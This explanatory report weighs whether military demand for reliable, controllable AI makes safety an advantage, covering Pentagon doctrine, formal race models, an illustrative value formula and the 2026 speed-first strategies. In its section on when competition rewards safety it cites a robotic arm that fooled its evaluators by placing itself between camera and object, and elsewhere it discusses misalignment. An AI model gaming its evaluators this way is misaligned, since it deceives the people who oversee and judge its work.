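# Does military demand for reliable and controllable AI make safety an advantage between rival states?

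## What armed forces mean by reliability and control

Military artificial intelligence is software that does part of the perceiving, predicting or deciding for an armed force, such as picking vehicles out of drone video or steering a missile in its last seconds of flight. Armed forces want it to work as ordered, to keep working when an enemy interferes, and to stop when a commander calls it off. Much of this overlaps with what AI researchers mean by safety. Rivalry between states should push governments toward safety if a safer system is also a better weapon, and away from it if making a system safer takes extra time or reduces its capability.

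In April 2026 the US Department of Defense approved new doctrine for choosing targets. It describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. In current practice, as the doctrine describes it, humans initiate actions. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

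### Four terms

Reliability is the probability that, under stated conditions, a system does what its makers designed it to do and what its commanders ordered. Emelia Probasco's 2022 paper *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of image-recognition software that correctly identifies mobile missile carriers 99.99 per cent of the time. Its users need that accuracy not to drift down to 98 per cent. Such a drop would raise the error rate from one in 10,000 to one in 50, a 200-fold increase. Each error in the example is a missile carrier that the software labels as something like a passenger bus.

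The words "under stated conditions" matter because conditions in war rarely match the stated ones. Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when conditions change or an opponent interferes. Probasco describes a recognition system tuned to one region's woodland camouflage, which a force then moves to a region with different patterns. She discusses the case as an example of bias, but it equally illustrates a lack of robustness, and an enemy could deliberately cause the same failure by repainting its equipment.

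The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US policy on weapons with autonomous functions, lists enemy jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) as causes of failure, alongside coding errors and human mistakes. A missile that flies perfectly on the test range but chases a decoy in combat has therefore failed, even if every component worked. Minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and the department specifies that it does not mean removing risk by never engaging targets. A civilian safety engineer might find this odd, since a car that doesn't start is safe, but an interceptor that doesn't launch fails to stop the incoming missile.

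Controllability, which official US and NATO texts call governability, is the ability of commanders to direct, limit, interrupt and switch off a system. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon with autonomous functions must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A ship's defensive gun, for example, can fire on incoming missiles faster than any crew could. Nobody approves each shot, but an operator watches and can halt the gun if it swings toward a friendly helicopter. Having a switch does not ensure that the operator can react in the few seconds available.

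Such a gun is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition because, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. But Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means. The Pentagon's wording may also change soon. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

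A weapon can have one of these properties without the other. A torpedo that hits whatever it locks on to, and that nobody can recall, is reliable but uncontrollable, while a hand-flown drone with a bad motor is controllable but unreliable. Official language sometimes blurs the difference. Under the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, a "reliable" system has well-defined uses and undergoes testing for safety, security and effectiveness throughout its life. Probasco objects that engineers have to verify those three things separately, and that the definition leaves out what they ordinarily mean by reliability, which is consistent performance over time.

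Assurance is the testing, analysis and record-keeping that justify confidence in a system before and during use. It adds nothing to the weapon itself. What it changes is how much a commander can know about the weapon, and so how far he or she can plan around it. Defences against drones offer an example, because a base that wants to install one needs more than the hardware. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of a Pentagon release from 2026, lists four approvals that had held such systems up: authority to operate, clearance to use radio frequencies, a weapons safety review and a legal review. The memorandum behind the release directs officials to use earlier test data for comparable decisions, and the armed services are not to repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration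 and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Good records thus save time for the next unit. (Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy of the memorandum, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported in November.)

### Testing and certification

Evidence of this kind comes mainly from two sorts of test. In developmental testing, engineers check the parts and then the whole system against the specification while they are still building it, and repair what fails. In operational testing, the people who will use the system try it in conditions like those in which they will fight. For the cybersecurity part of such tests, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) calls for representative users and a representative environment, which can include maintainers, the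 help desk and hostile hackers. A system can pass developmental testing and still perform poorly in operational testing. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, warn that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance; a better score on a set of test images need not mean that a gun crew hits more targets. Certification is the formal decision, based on this evidence, that a force may use a system for stated purposes. For many autonomous weapons, the Pentagon requires senior officials to approve the system twice, before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

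Engineers can alter software after every test, so the 2023 directive requires fresh testing of later changes to make sure that they have not degraded critical safety features. Before approving a weapon for fielding, reviewers must also verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Speed supports assurance in that case, but the two may conflict in the buying model that the Pentagon laid out in October 2026 for autonomous systems. Competitions, exercises and combat performance are to determine which systems it buys in quantity, according to an official letter described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is the most realistic operational test, but the troops who conduct it suffer the consequences when systems fail.

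### Why race models treat safety as a cost

Much of the theory about rivalry over AI assumes instead that safety slows a competitor down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the basic model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

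How much safety a team chooses depends on how much it minds losing. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity, e. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, its own included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. Against this gain stands the extra risk ε in the one case out of n in which the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at

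s = μ / (en)

as long as μ is smaller than en; otherwise every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each settles on s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one half. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams dislike each other half as much (e = 0.5), they both choose complete safety and the danger vanishes. Knowledge, oddly, makes things worse. When each of the two fully hostile teams learns its own capability, the chance of disaster goes from a half to two thirds, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble.

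These results depend on the model treating safety only as a deduction from a team's score. No team wins because its product works better than the others, and none drops out because its product fails during development. Any disaster comes after the race is won. That may be a fair description of a race to a single invention, but it less obviously describes two armies that have to use what they build, repeatedly, against each other. The size of the deduction matters too. When μ is high, skill counts for much more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research toward approaches of that kind.

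Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, turned the penalty into a number that can be large, small or even negative. They take the term "safety tax" from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, for the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values compared with an equivalent system that is not. In their model each developer divides computing power between performance, p, and safety, s, and the safety it gets is

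s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

where X is the computing power that goes into safety, A and α describe how productive that spending is, and θ is the parameter for the tax. In the main version of the model, s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. Say those odds are 9 to 1, a 90 per cent chance, and the developer doubles performance without spending more on safety. If θ is 1, the odds halve to 4.5 to 1, or about 82 per cent. If θ is 0, nothing happens to them. If θ is −1, they double to 18 to 1, or about 95 per cent, and better performance has brought extra safety free of charge.

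Jensen and colleagues expect a low or negative θ where buyers think a system performs well only if it is safe. Their example is the driverless car, which customers are unlikely to buy unless it is both capable and safe. But Jensen and colleagues expect the tax to return when the extra performance comes from a decision to use a system more widely, such as allowing a self-driving mode on city streets as well as highways. A military counterpart would be an anti-ship missile that commanders first allow only over open ocean and later in a strait full of merchant vessels.

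When θ is low, rivals of similar capability keep their safety high, but when it is high, their closeness leads them to cut corners. Spending more on performance and safety in equal proportion raises safety only if the extra computing power improves safety more than the gain in performance erodes it. The three researchers judge that a significant trade-off is probably the more likely case for advanced AI. However, they solved the model numerically at selected values, which shows how the outcome depends on θ but not what θ is for any real weapon.

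Both models are also hard to apply to armies. "Safety" in them means avoiding a disaster that harms every competitor, while generals want reliability to prevent failures that would harm their own forces first.

### A formula for military value

A simple formula shows how reliability could add to strength. Let c be capability, or what a system achieves when it works; r its reliability; and h the harm to one's own side when it fails, as a fraction of c. Its military value is then

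V = c[r − (1 − r)h]

The formula is an illustration made for this report. The first term is the average gain from successes, and the second subtracts the average loss from failures, such as a missile battery shooting down a friendly aircraft. With h = 0.5, the loss from a failure is half as large as the gain from a success.

| Reliability (r) | Value at c = 100 | Value at c = 150 | Gain from extra capability |
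|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −20 | −30 | −10 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 85 | 127.5 | 42.5 |

The same improvement in capability is worth more than twice as much at r = 0.9 as at r = 0.6. Likewise, ten extra points of reliability add 15 to the value of the less capable system and 22.5 to that of the more capable one. Capability and reliability are therefore what economists call complements, meaning that having more of one raises the value of adding more of the other. This holds even without self-inflicted harm. With h = 0 the formula becomes V = cr, and the extra capability still adds 30 at the lower reliability and 45 at the higher.

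The parameter h sets a minimum for reliability. Value is zero where r = h/(1 + h), which is one third when h = 0.5. Below that point, fielding the system does net harm, and extra capability increases that harm. The minimum depends on the weapon. A cheap drone that fails by dropping into an empty field has an h close to zero, so almost any reliability will justify launching it. For an air-defence battery that fails by destroying its own side's jets, h might be 2, and the battery would have to work two times in three to break even.

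The safety tax still applies, because the formula measures how much reliability is worth to an army, while θ measures how hard it is to produce. An army that values reliability can therefore have good reason to give some of it up. The force in the table with c = 100 and r = 0.9 has a system worth 85. If it can reach c = 150 only by accepting lower reliability, the new system is still worth more than 85 as long as r stays above about 0.71.

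The formula also has no term for time, so when it compares a system that is ready today with a better one that is ready in three years, it ignores the risk of losing a war in between. It treats r as fixed, although an opponent will look for decoys or jamming signals that lower it, and may be deciding at the same time how much testing to skip. And h covers only harm to the force itself, so civilian deaths do not reduce V. The Pentagon's definition of an unintended engagement is broader and includes harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

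People disagree about how much those omissions matter and how large the tax is, and they take three positions. The first is that safer systems are stronger, because a force that can trust and direct its weapons gets more out of every gain in capability, so military competition rewards safety. The second is that speed matters more than assurance, because a force that fields a flawed system early and repairs it in use will beat one that waits for proof. The third is that armies will buy the reliability and control that protect their own troops and missions, but will spend too little on protecting civilians and other countries, or on preventing an AI system from acting outside its operators' authority in a way that they cannot reliably stop.

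## The case that safer systems are stronger systems

People who believe that safer systems are stronger argue that unreliable weapons lose battles and kill the people who use them, and that commanders won't use weapons they don't trust. When commanders do trust a weapon, they can give it more information and more freedom to act. On this view, the state that first learns to show which of its systems deserve trust can use more of its capability than its rivals can use of theirs, and could pull ahead even of a rival with the best software.

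### Weapons that fail and weapons left idle

The standard examples of the first step come from air defence. In 1991 a software timing error kept an American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. *Off Target* (2026), a CNAS working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, credits incidents like these with driving decades of investment in testing.

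AI can fail in less familiar ways. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn of brittleness, in which a model's performance drops rapidly under conditions outside its training data. Suppose engineers train a targeting model on images from many climates but test it only in temperate parts of Europe. Each adjustment to improve its test results may fit it more closely to European conditions and make it worse in tropical terrain it had already learned to handle. An army using the model might not discover the problem until it was fighting in the tropics.

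Armies are cautious partly because they know they depend on their equipment. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, writes that "[m]ilitaries want their systems to work" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), an article mainly about nuclear risk. He reasons that a system with large safety flaws by definition does not work well. He also expects commanders to resist handing full control to machines, and he names the difficulty of validating AI as a key obstacle to its adoption by the American military.

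Caution can also keep good weapons out of use. When the American Civil War began, breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature technology, yet leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders they knew. Horowitz cites research finding that the delay in adopting the newer rifles probably hurt the Union Army's performance. He also cites a survey from about a decade ago of soldiers who might have to call for air support. They preferred crewed aircraft to drones even when the two had identical capabilities. He uses the term "trust gap" for cases like this, where people think a technology is less effective than it is.

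The formula for military value, V = c[r − (1 − r)h], gives the value lost when a commander misjudges a system's reliability. Suppose the air-defence battery with h = 2, which breaks even when it works two times in three, has a capability, c, of 100. If its real reliability is 0.8 but its commander believes it is 0.6, he leaves it off and forgoes a value of 100 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 2) = 40. If its real reliability is 0.6 but he believes it is 0.8, he switches it on and gets 100 × (0.6 − 0.4 × 2) = −20. A test programme that established the true reliability would be worth 40 in the first case and 20 in the second, even if the battery itself stayed the same.

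The second step is thus a good argument for assurance, but a weaker one for making the weapon itself safer. It also assumes that commanders start out sceptical, which is often untrue. In Horowitz's account, people tend to be overconfident in a new technology before the trust gap opens, and only later do their expectations match its performance. He attributes the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. He also cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people monitored a task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, missing events that it failed to flag and following its bad advice even when their training and other, fully valid indicators contradicted it.

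An army that overconfidently rushes a bad system into service may later fail to adopt a good one. Early accidents can turn a bureaucracy against the whole technology, which Horowitz calls adoption backsliding.

### Trust as the limit on what AI may do

The third step concerns permission. Organisations that use AI for intelligence analysis generally restrict the data it can access. Planning systems are not authorised to carry out their plans, and systems that assist with cyber operations run in sealed test environments under human oversight. These restrictions limit what the software can contribute. An analyst's assistant would be more useful if it had access to more intelligence, and a planning system would be more useful if it were connected to the command network.

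Until recently such limits made little difference, because the models were not good enough to do much more. CNAS argues that this is changing and that trust will replace capability as the "binding constraint", an economist's term for the limit that holds output down. If a system drafted an operational plan in ten minutes and staff officers then spent five hours checking it, a system twice as fast would save five minutes, while one that needed only an hour of checking would save four hours.

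The working paper therefore concludes that the decisive edge between rivals will go to whoever can deploy systems they can rely on. Horowitz gives some independent support to the idea that having the technology is not enough. He judges that leading in a technology accounts for less than half of the military power it brings, and that the winners are usually those who work out the strategy and doctrine for using it. He also warns that sharing information on military AI with a rival might make the rival's systems more reliable "and therefore more effective". A government that worries about this already sees reliability as a source of military strength.

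Still, the argument about trust is a forecast. CNAS says that capability has generally been the binding constraint so far. Trust also differs from capability because officials can decide to do without it, for example by ordering that an untrustworthy model be connected to a command network. In its January 2026 AI strategy, which the working paper quotes, the Pentagon judged moving too slowly to be a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning an imperfect match between what a system pursues and what its users intend. Misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability, since greater capability can make it worse. Trust will act as a limit only if commanders or their superiors refuse to use systems they cannot vouch for.

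### Lower thresholds and weaker forces

Safety engineering provides a different argument for a similar conclusion. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) starts from the risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody has to act. Engineers often express this threshold as a permitted rate of failure. Under a common four-level scale, a safety function at the lowest level may fail in 1 to 10 per cent of the cases when it is needed, and one at the strictest level in 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. Over 100,000 such cases, that means 1,000 to 10,000 failures at the lowest level and 1 to 10 at the strictest.

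Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, point out that engineers developed safety engineering methods to make critical infrastructure and defence systems perform. These methods include requirements for reliability, robustness and availability, so a defence ministry that lowers its thresholds for AI is agreeing to buy equipment that fails more often. They cite Vice President JD Vance, who said in 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants. They reply that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering.

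Their other complaint is that AI companies use the field's terms without their original meaning. A safety case, for instance, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and there is no test for vehicles in general. But general-purpose AI models often come with scores on generic tasks, which are weak evidence of whether the models can identify a target. An official who sees the familiar terms may approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety". According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate such models, followed the companies' approach and ended with the creation of a new unit for rapid experimentation.

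Khlaaf and Myers West use the Cold War to argue that a state can keep strict safety thresholds during an arms race. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed early methods of risk analysis while the United States was racing the Soviet Union. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in daily life. Khlaaf and Myers West believe the standards that grew out of such work helped the United States gain its technological and military advantage.

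The United States could be reckless with nuclear weapons even though it was careful with reactors. According to a 2017 report by Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center, the leaders of the American nuclear weapons programme went ahead with tests without being confident about the effect on the atmosphere, and they had not imagined the danger of thermonuclear fallout. They were more worried that deterrence would fail.

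Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, cites the Belfer report as evidence in his legal article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The article is about a belief he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, that a month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Abiri argues that this belief makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, oversight slows development enough to matter, and the benefits of arriving first exceed the dangers of arriving without safeguards.

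On whether a lead can last, Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of rival models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank there from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. This supports the fourth step of the case for safety, because if rivals can soon copy each other's models, the advantage has to come from how well each can use them. But the figures end in early 2025 and measure users' opinions of chatbots, so the gap between two armies' working systems could be much wider.

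The evidence that oversight causes little delay is mixed. After a 1992 law introduced user fees and fixed deadlines, the median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug eventually fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. That shows better organisation can shorten a review, but an army tempted to skip testing is choosing between review and no review. Abiri also reports that Chinese regulators delayed the technology company Baidu's chatbot by about six months. He cites this to show that China regulates AI too, but six months is a substantial delay in a contest where he measures leads in months.

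Abiri expects deregulation to help hostile states and groups first with cyberattacks and disinformation, and then with biological weapons. Finally, he expects it to produce very capable AI that nobody can control. He grants that such AI remains unproven, but he takes the possibility seriously and thinks governments might get only one chance to align it. Khlaaf and Myers West, by contrast, call existential risk from AI speculative and accuse those who invoke it of helping to weaken the standards that protect people now. CNAS is closer to Abiri in treating misalignment as a real problem.

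So writers who disagree about the largest risk agree that a country weakens itself when it lowers its safety standards to get ahead. Their agreement is some evidence for the claim, although they do not all mean the same thing by safety. Only Khlaaf and Myers West mean something close to what a general means by a reliable weapon, because they want tested equipment that meets a numerical threshold. Abiri wants legal oversight of AI companies, and the CNAS paper deals with whether a model pursues its users' goals.

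### When competition would reward safety

Even if all four steps are correct, rivalry between states will not automatically make their systems safer. Reliability can be valuable to an army that never finds out it lacks it. For competition to push armies toward safety, failures have to meet three conditions:

- Failures must be visible, so that somebody notices that the system did not do its job.
- They must be attributable, so that people can trace them to the system and do not simply blame the crew, the enemy or bad luck.
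- They must be costly to whoever decides how much to test the system and when to field it.

When all three conditions hold, an army has the knowledge and the motive to fix a fault. If one is missing, a faulty system may stay in service even in an intense rivalry. The Dhahran failure clearly met the first two, since a missile got through and investigators could find an error in the timing software. The victims were the army's own soldiers, and although they had not chosen the software, an army has strong reasons to prevent such losses.

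Failures are harder to see in systems that sort information. An interceptor that misses leaves wreckage, but if software overlooks a missile launcher in hours of drone video, nobody knows unless the launcher turns up some other way. Tests can also mislead. CNAS describes a robotic arm whose human evaluators watched it through a camera and rewarded it for grasping objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that in combat, operators who trust a system too much are less likely to notice its failures.

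Errors are harder to trace in a neural network than in conventional software, because the network learns its behaviour from data instead of following written rules that engineers can read. Armies also link systems together. Khlaaf and Myers West describe Israeli forces in Gaza using AI to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, and warn that errors in this process may feed into other software that recommends targets. After a wrong strike, investigators might have to work out whether the fault lay in the translation, the recommendation or an officer's misjudgement of sound advice. If they look only at the officer's decision, any fault in the software will go uncorrected.

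Militaries have less reason to fix a fault when it harms someone else. Another Israeli algorithm used data from nearby cell towers to predict how many civilians an attack might affect. According to an account cited by Khlaaf and Myers West, it made no allowance for phones that were switched off or for children without phones. When such an estimate is too low, the people who die are not the ones who chose the algorithm. Companies also have reasons to neglect faults that will appear later. CNAS says that AI developers have a commercial interest in alignment, because distrust could limit sales, but that hundreds of billions of dollars in company value depend on visible signs that one model is better than another. This makes it hard for managers to take scarce researchers and computing power away from this year's competition to work on a failure that may first appear in a war fought by others.

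## The case that speed matters more than assurance

An army that waits for testing to prove a weapon must fight with what it already has until then. If drones attack a base while its new jammers await approval, soldiers must defend it without them, even if the jammers did well in trials. People who put speed first think officials overlook the losses caused by waiting when they call for more testing. They also expect a flawed weapon to improve faster in soldiers' hands than on a test range, so the army that fields it early could also end up with the more reliable weapon.

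### Learning in use

Real use produces data that a test range cannot. Testers can imitate an enemy, but a real enemy tries things they did not think of, and soldiers use equipment in ways its designers did not plan for. The US Navy gained a lot of such experience in 2026. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao wrote that its forces had defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies that year, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026).

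Stuart Wagner, then the Navy Department's chief data and AI officer, warned in 2025 that the service could not turn its sensor data into new tactics or software fast enough for a possible war with China. Much of the data sat unused aboard ships and aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025).

Software at least lets a force act on such lessons quickly. A new missile motor can take years, while engineers can sometimes send a corrected program to a whole fleet in days. Two hypothetical forces put drones into service on the same day. The first force's drone fails on 40 per cent of flights, but its software is updated every week. The second force's drone fails on 20 per cent, but its approval process allows an update only every four weeks. If each update removes a tenth of the remaining failures, the first force has the more reliable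 drone by the ninth week. After twelve weeks its drone fails on 11 per cent of flights, and its rival's on 15 per cent.

The result depends on every update being an improvement. Engineers can fix only the failures that troops notice and report, and a hurried fix may introduce new faults. On the other hand, the example leaves out the enemy, who will keep changing frequencies and decoys, so a drone that passed a two-year test programme may have been tested against jamming that nobody uses any more.

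There is little evidence for the most ambitious claim, that an early lead compounds because the force that is ahead gathers more data, builds better software and so uses it more. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that America's adversaries had "a head start" in small drones but that the United States would leap past them by the end of 2027, as Harper reported for DefenseScoop. If head starts in drones compounded strongly, nobody could expect to overtake that quickly. The losses an army suffers while it waits are a stronger argument for speed.

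### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth set out the position most fully in a six-page memorandum of 9 January 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War 2026). (The Pentagon has also used the name Department of War since late 2025.) He describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". He then writes, in the passage CNAS quotes, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

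Hegseth does not define alignment. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* takes the word to refer to the AI systems themselves, as AI researchers do. But the sentence comes in a passage about cycle times and adoption rates, so he may also have meant poor coordination between offices.

On either reading, he doesn't estimate the two risks or make an exception for dangerous uses. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models. Another, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The harm from a failure, h in the formula for military value, is small for a clerk's chatbot but could be very large for an agent that helps direct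 strikes, so putting speed first might be right for the chatbot and badly wrong for the agent.

Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". His reason is that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If he is right, a department that spends a year testing a model will have good evidence about it, but better models will be available by then. But evidence about one model does not automatically apply to its successor. A new model can be better on average and still be worse at a task that a particular unit depends on, and 30 days leaves little time to find out.

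Hegseth mentions testing in a passage about "blockers", along with data sharing, contracting and hiring. He ends the list with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which puts testing and certification among the obstacles, although the wording is clumsy and could also mean that the department should remove whatever slows testing down. Officials are to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is department policy, not statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it.

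The Navy Department, which includes the Marine Corps, adopted the same trade-off in July 2026. Its strategy repeats the judgement about imperfect alignment. The Decoder reports that it also calls for large language models and AI agents aboard warships and with Marine units, where they must keep working after an enemy has cut communications. According to DefenseScoop, the department was to set up an AI War Council by the end of 2026 to "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to its rules for sharing and classifying data and for deploying AI. Settling these questions in advance is probably better than improvising during a war, but officials will have to decide which rules to relax before they know what the war is like.

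### Delay as a risk to be weighed

Hegseth made a more careful version of the argument in his memorandum of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. When testing points to a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approval, so operators can use the system while others finish the longer-term documentation. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against small drones. If an office has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.

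These rules correct a bias toward delay. An official who approves a jammer that later disrupts a nearby airport can expect an inquiry, while one who spends six months on the paperwork seldom has to answer for a drone attack in the meantime. But the rules could create the opposite bias, because officials now have to explain a refusal more than an approval, and a busy official can interpret "manageable" very loosely.

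Still, the memorandum gives assurance more weight than the January strategy does. According to the Pentagon release, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the policy does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members, or change the rules on when forces may use counter-drone systems. The promise to cut the wait for authority to operate from months to days or weeks applies only to systems that testers have already validated. Officials also may not count a system's delivery as a success until operators can use it lawfully and safely.

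Fast approvals of this kind depend on tests that different services will accept, and in March 2026 Joint Interagency Task Force 401 adopted standard guidelines for testing counter-drone technology. The task force reviewed its own first six months in *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery* (2026) and concluded that "speed and accountability can coexist", though it was itself responsible for the speed.

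The corrected copy of the memorandum, dated 5 November, kept this balance. Vincent reports that the changes concern lawyers. Hegseth removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to coordinate legal help and assist with fielding reviews. The services now forward completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. Officials must still record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

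### Project Agincourt

Two days after he signed the counter-drone memorandum, Hegseth proposed a much larger change. In a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia, he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer and a one-year effort, Project Agincourt, to prepare for it. Under what he calls "warfighting acquisition", soldiers, engineers and private companies would develop systems together in short cycles, with money and decisions closer to front-line units, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The department would then expand the systems that do best in exercises and, when possible, combat. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that he took his model from Ukraine, and argued that its lesson is the value of being able to adapt rather than the superiority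 of any one type of drone.

Owen West, who directed the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon technology office, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. MeriTalk reports that in a letter of 19 October they promised that evidence "will decide outcomes" and that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Commanders must be able to use the systems in combat, and those in the Pacific may choose a different mix from those in Europe. The letter gives no date for operational testing to start. The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* also quotes them as saying "Urgency does not excuse imprecision". But they also intend to measure success by how quickly a usable solution reaches the unit with the problem.

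In early December 2026 the command was still a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November in which West and Strasiser wrote that the command's mission had official approval. They aimed to send President Trump a choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

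It is unclear how much of this needs Congress. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command by statute, but according to a guide in the National Law Review, the president can create one under existing law, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019, if he notifies Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the authority he already has.

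Hegseth named the project after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army. Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

### Selection instead of proof

West and Strasiser want weapons that work, and they expect to find them by trying many systems and keeping the ones that succeed. A traditional programme would specify one system and demand proof before fielding it. Their approach can work well when failures are common. If one drone hits its target on 60 per cent of flights and its competitor on 40 per cent, the better drone will win a contest of 50 flights each about 97 times in 100, even if nobody understands why it is better.

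Trials can miss rare faults. If the winning drone also has a fault that makes it attack a friendly vehicle once in every 1,000 flights, there is a 95 per cent chance that the fault will not appear in its 50 flights. If the army then buys the drone in quantity and flies it 100,000 times, it can expect about 100 such attacks. Finding the fault beforehand would take either many more flights or an engineer who knows where to look, and people running a fast programme are tempted to cut both forms of assurance. A peacetime force has the further problem that most of its evidence comes from exercises against other units of the same army.

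A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would create a similar robotics command with its own budget and operational test authority, according to the National Law Review. If the final law kept both, the organisation that promotes these systems would also have a large part in judging whether they work.

The January strategy can be criticized for replacing measures of performance with rates of adoption. Hegseth calls cycle time and adoption rates "decisive variables", and exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI and autonomy face a funding review. The Navy's main metric, "mean time to effect", is the time from capturing new data to producing a military response or adaptation, so a fast but mistaken response would score well. GenAI.mil reached 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch six months earlier, but that figure doesn't measure how often its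 answers were right.

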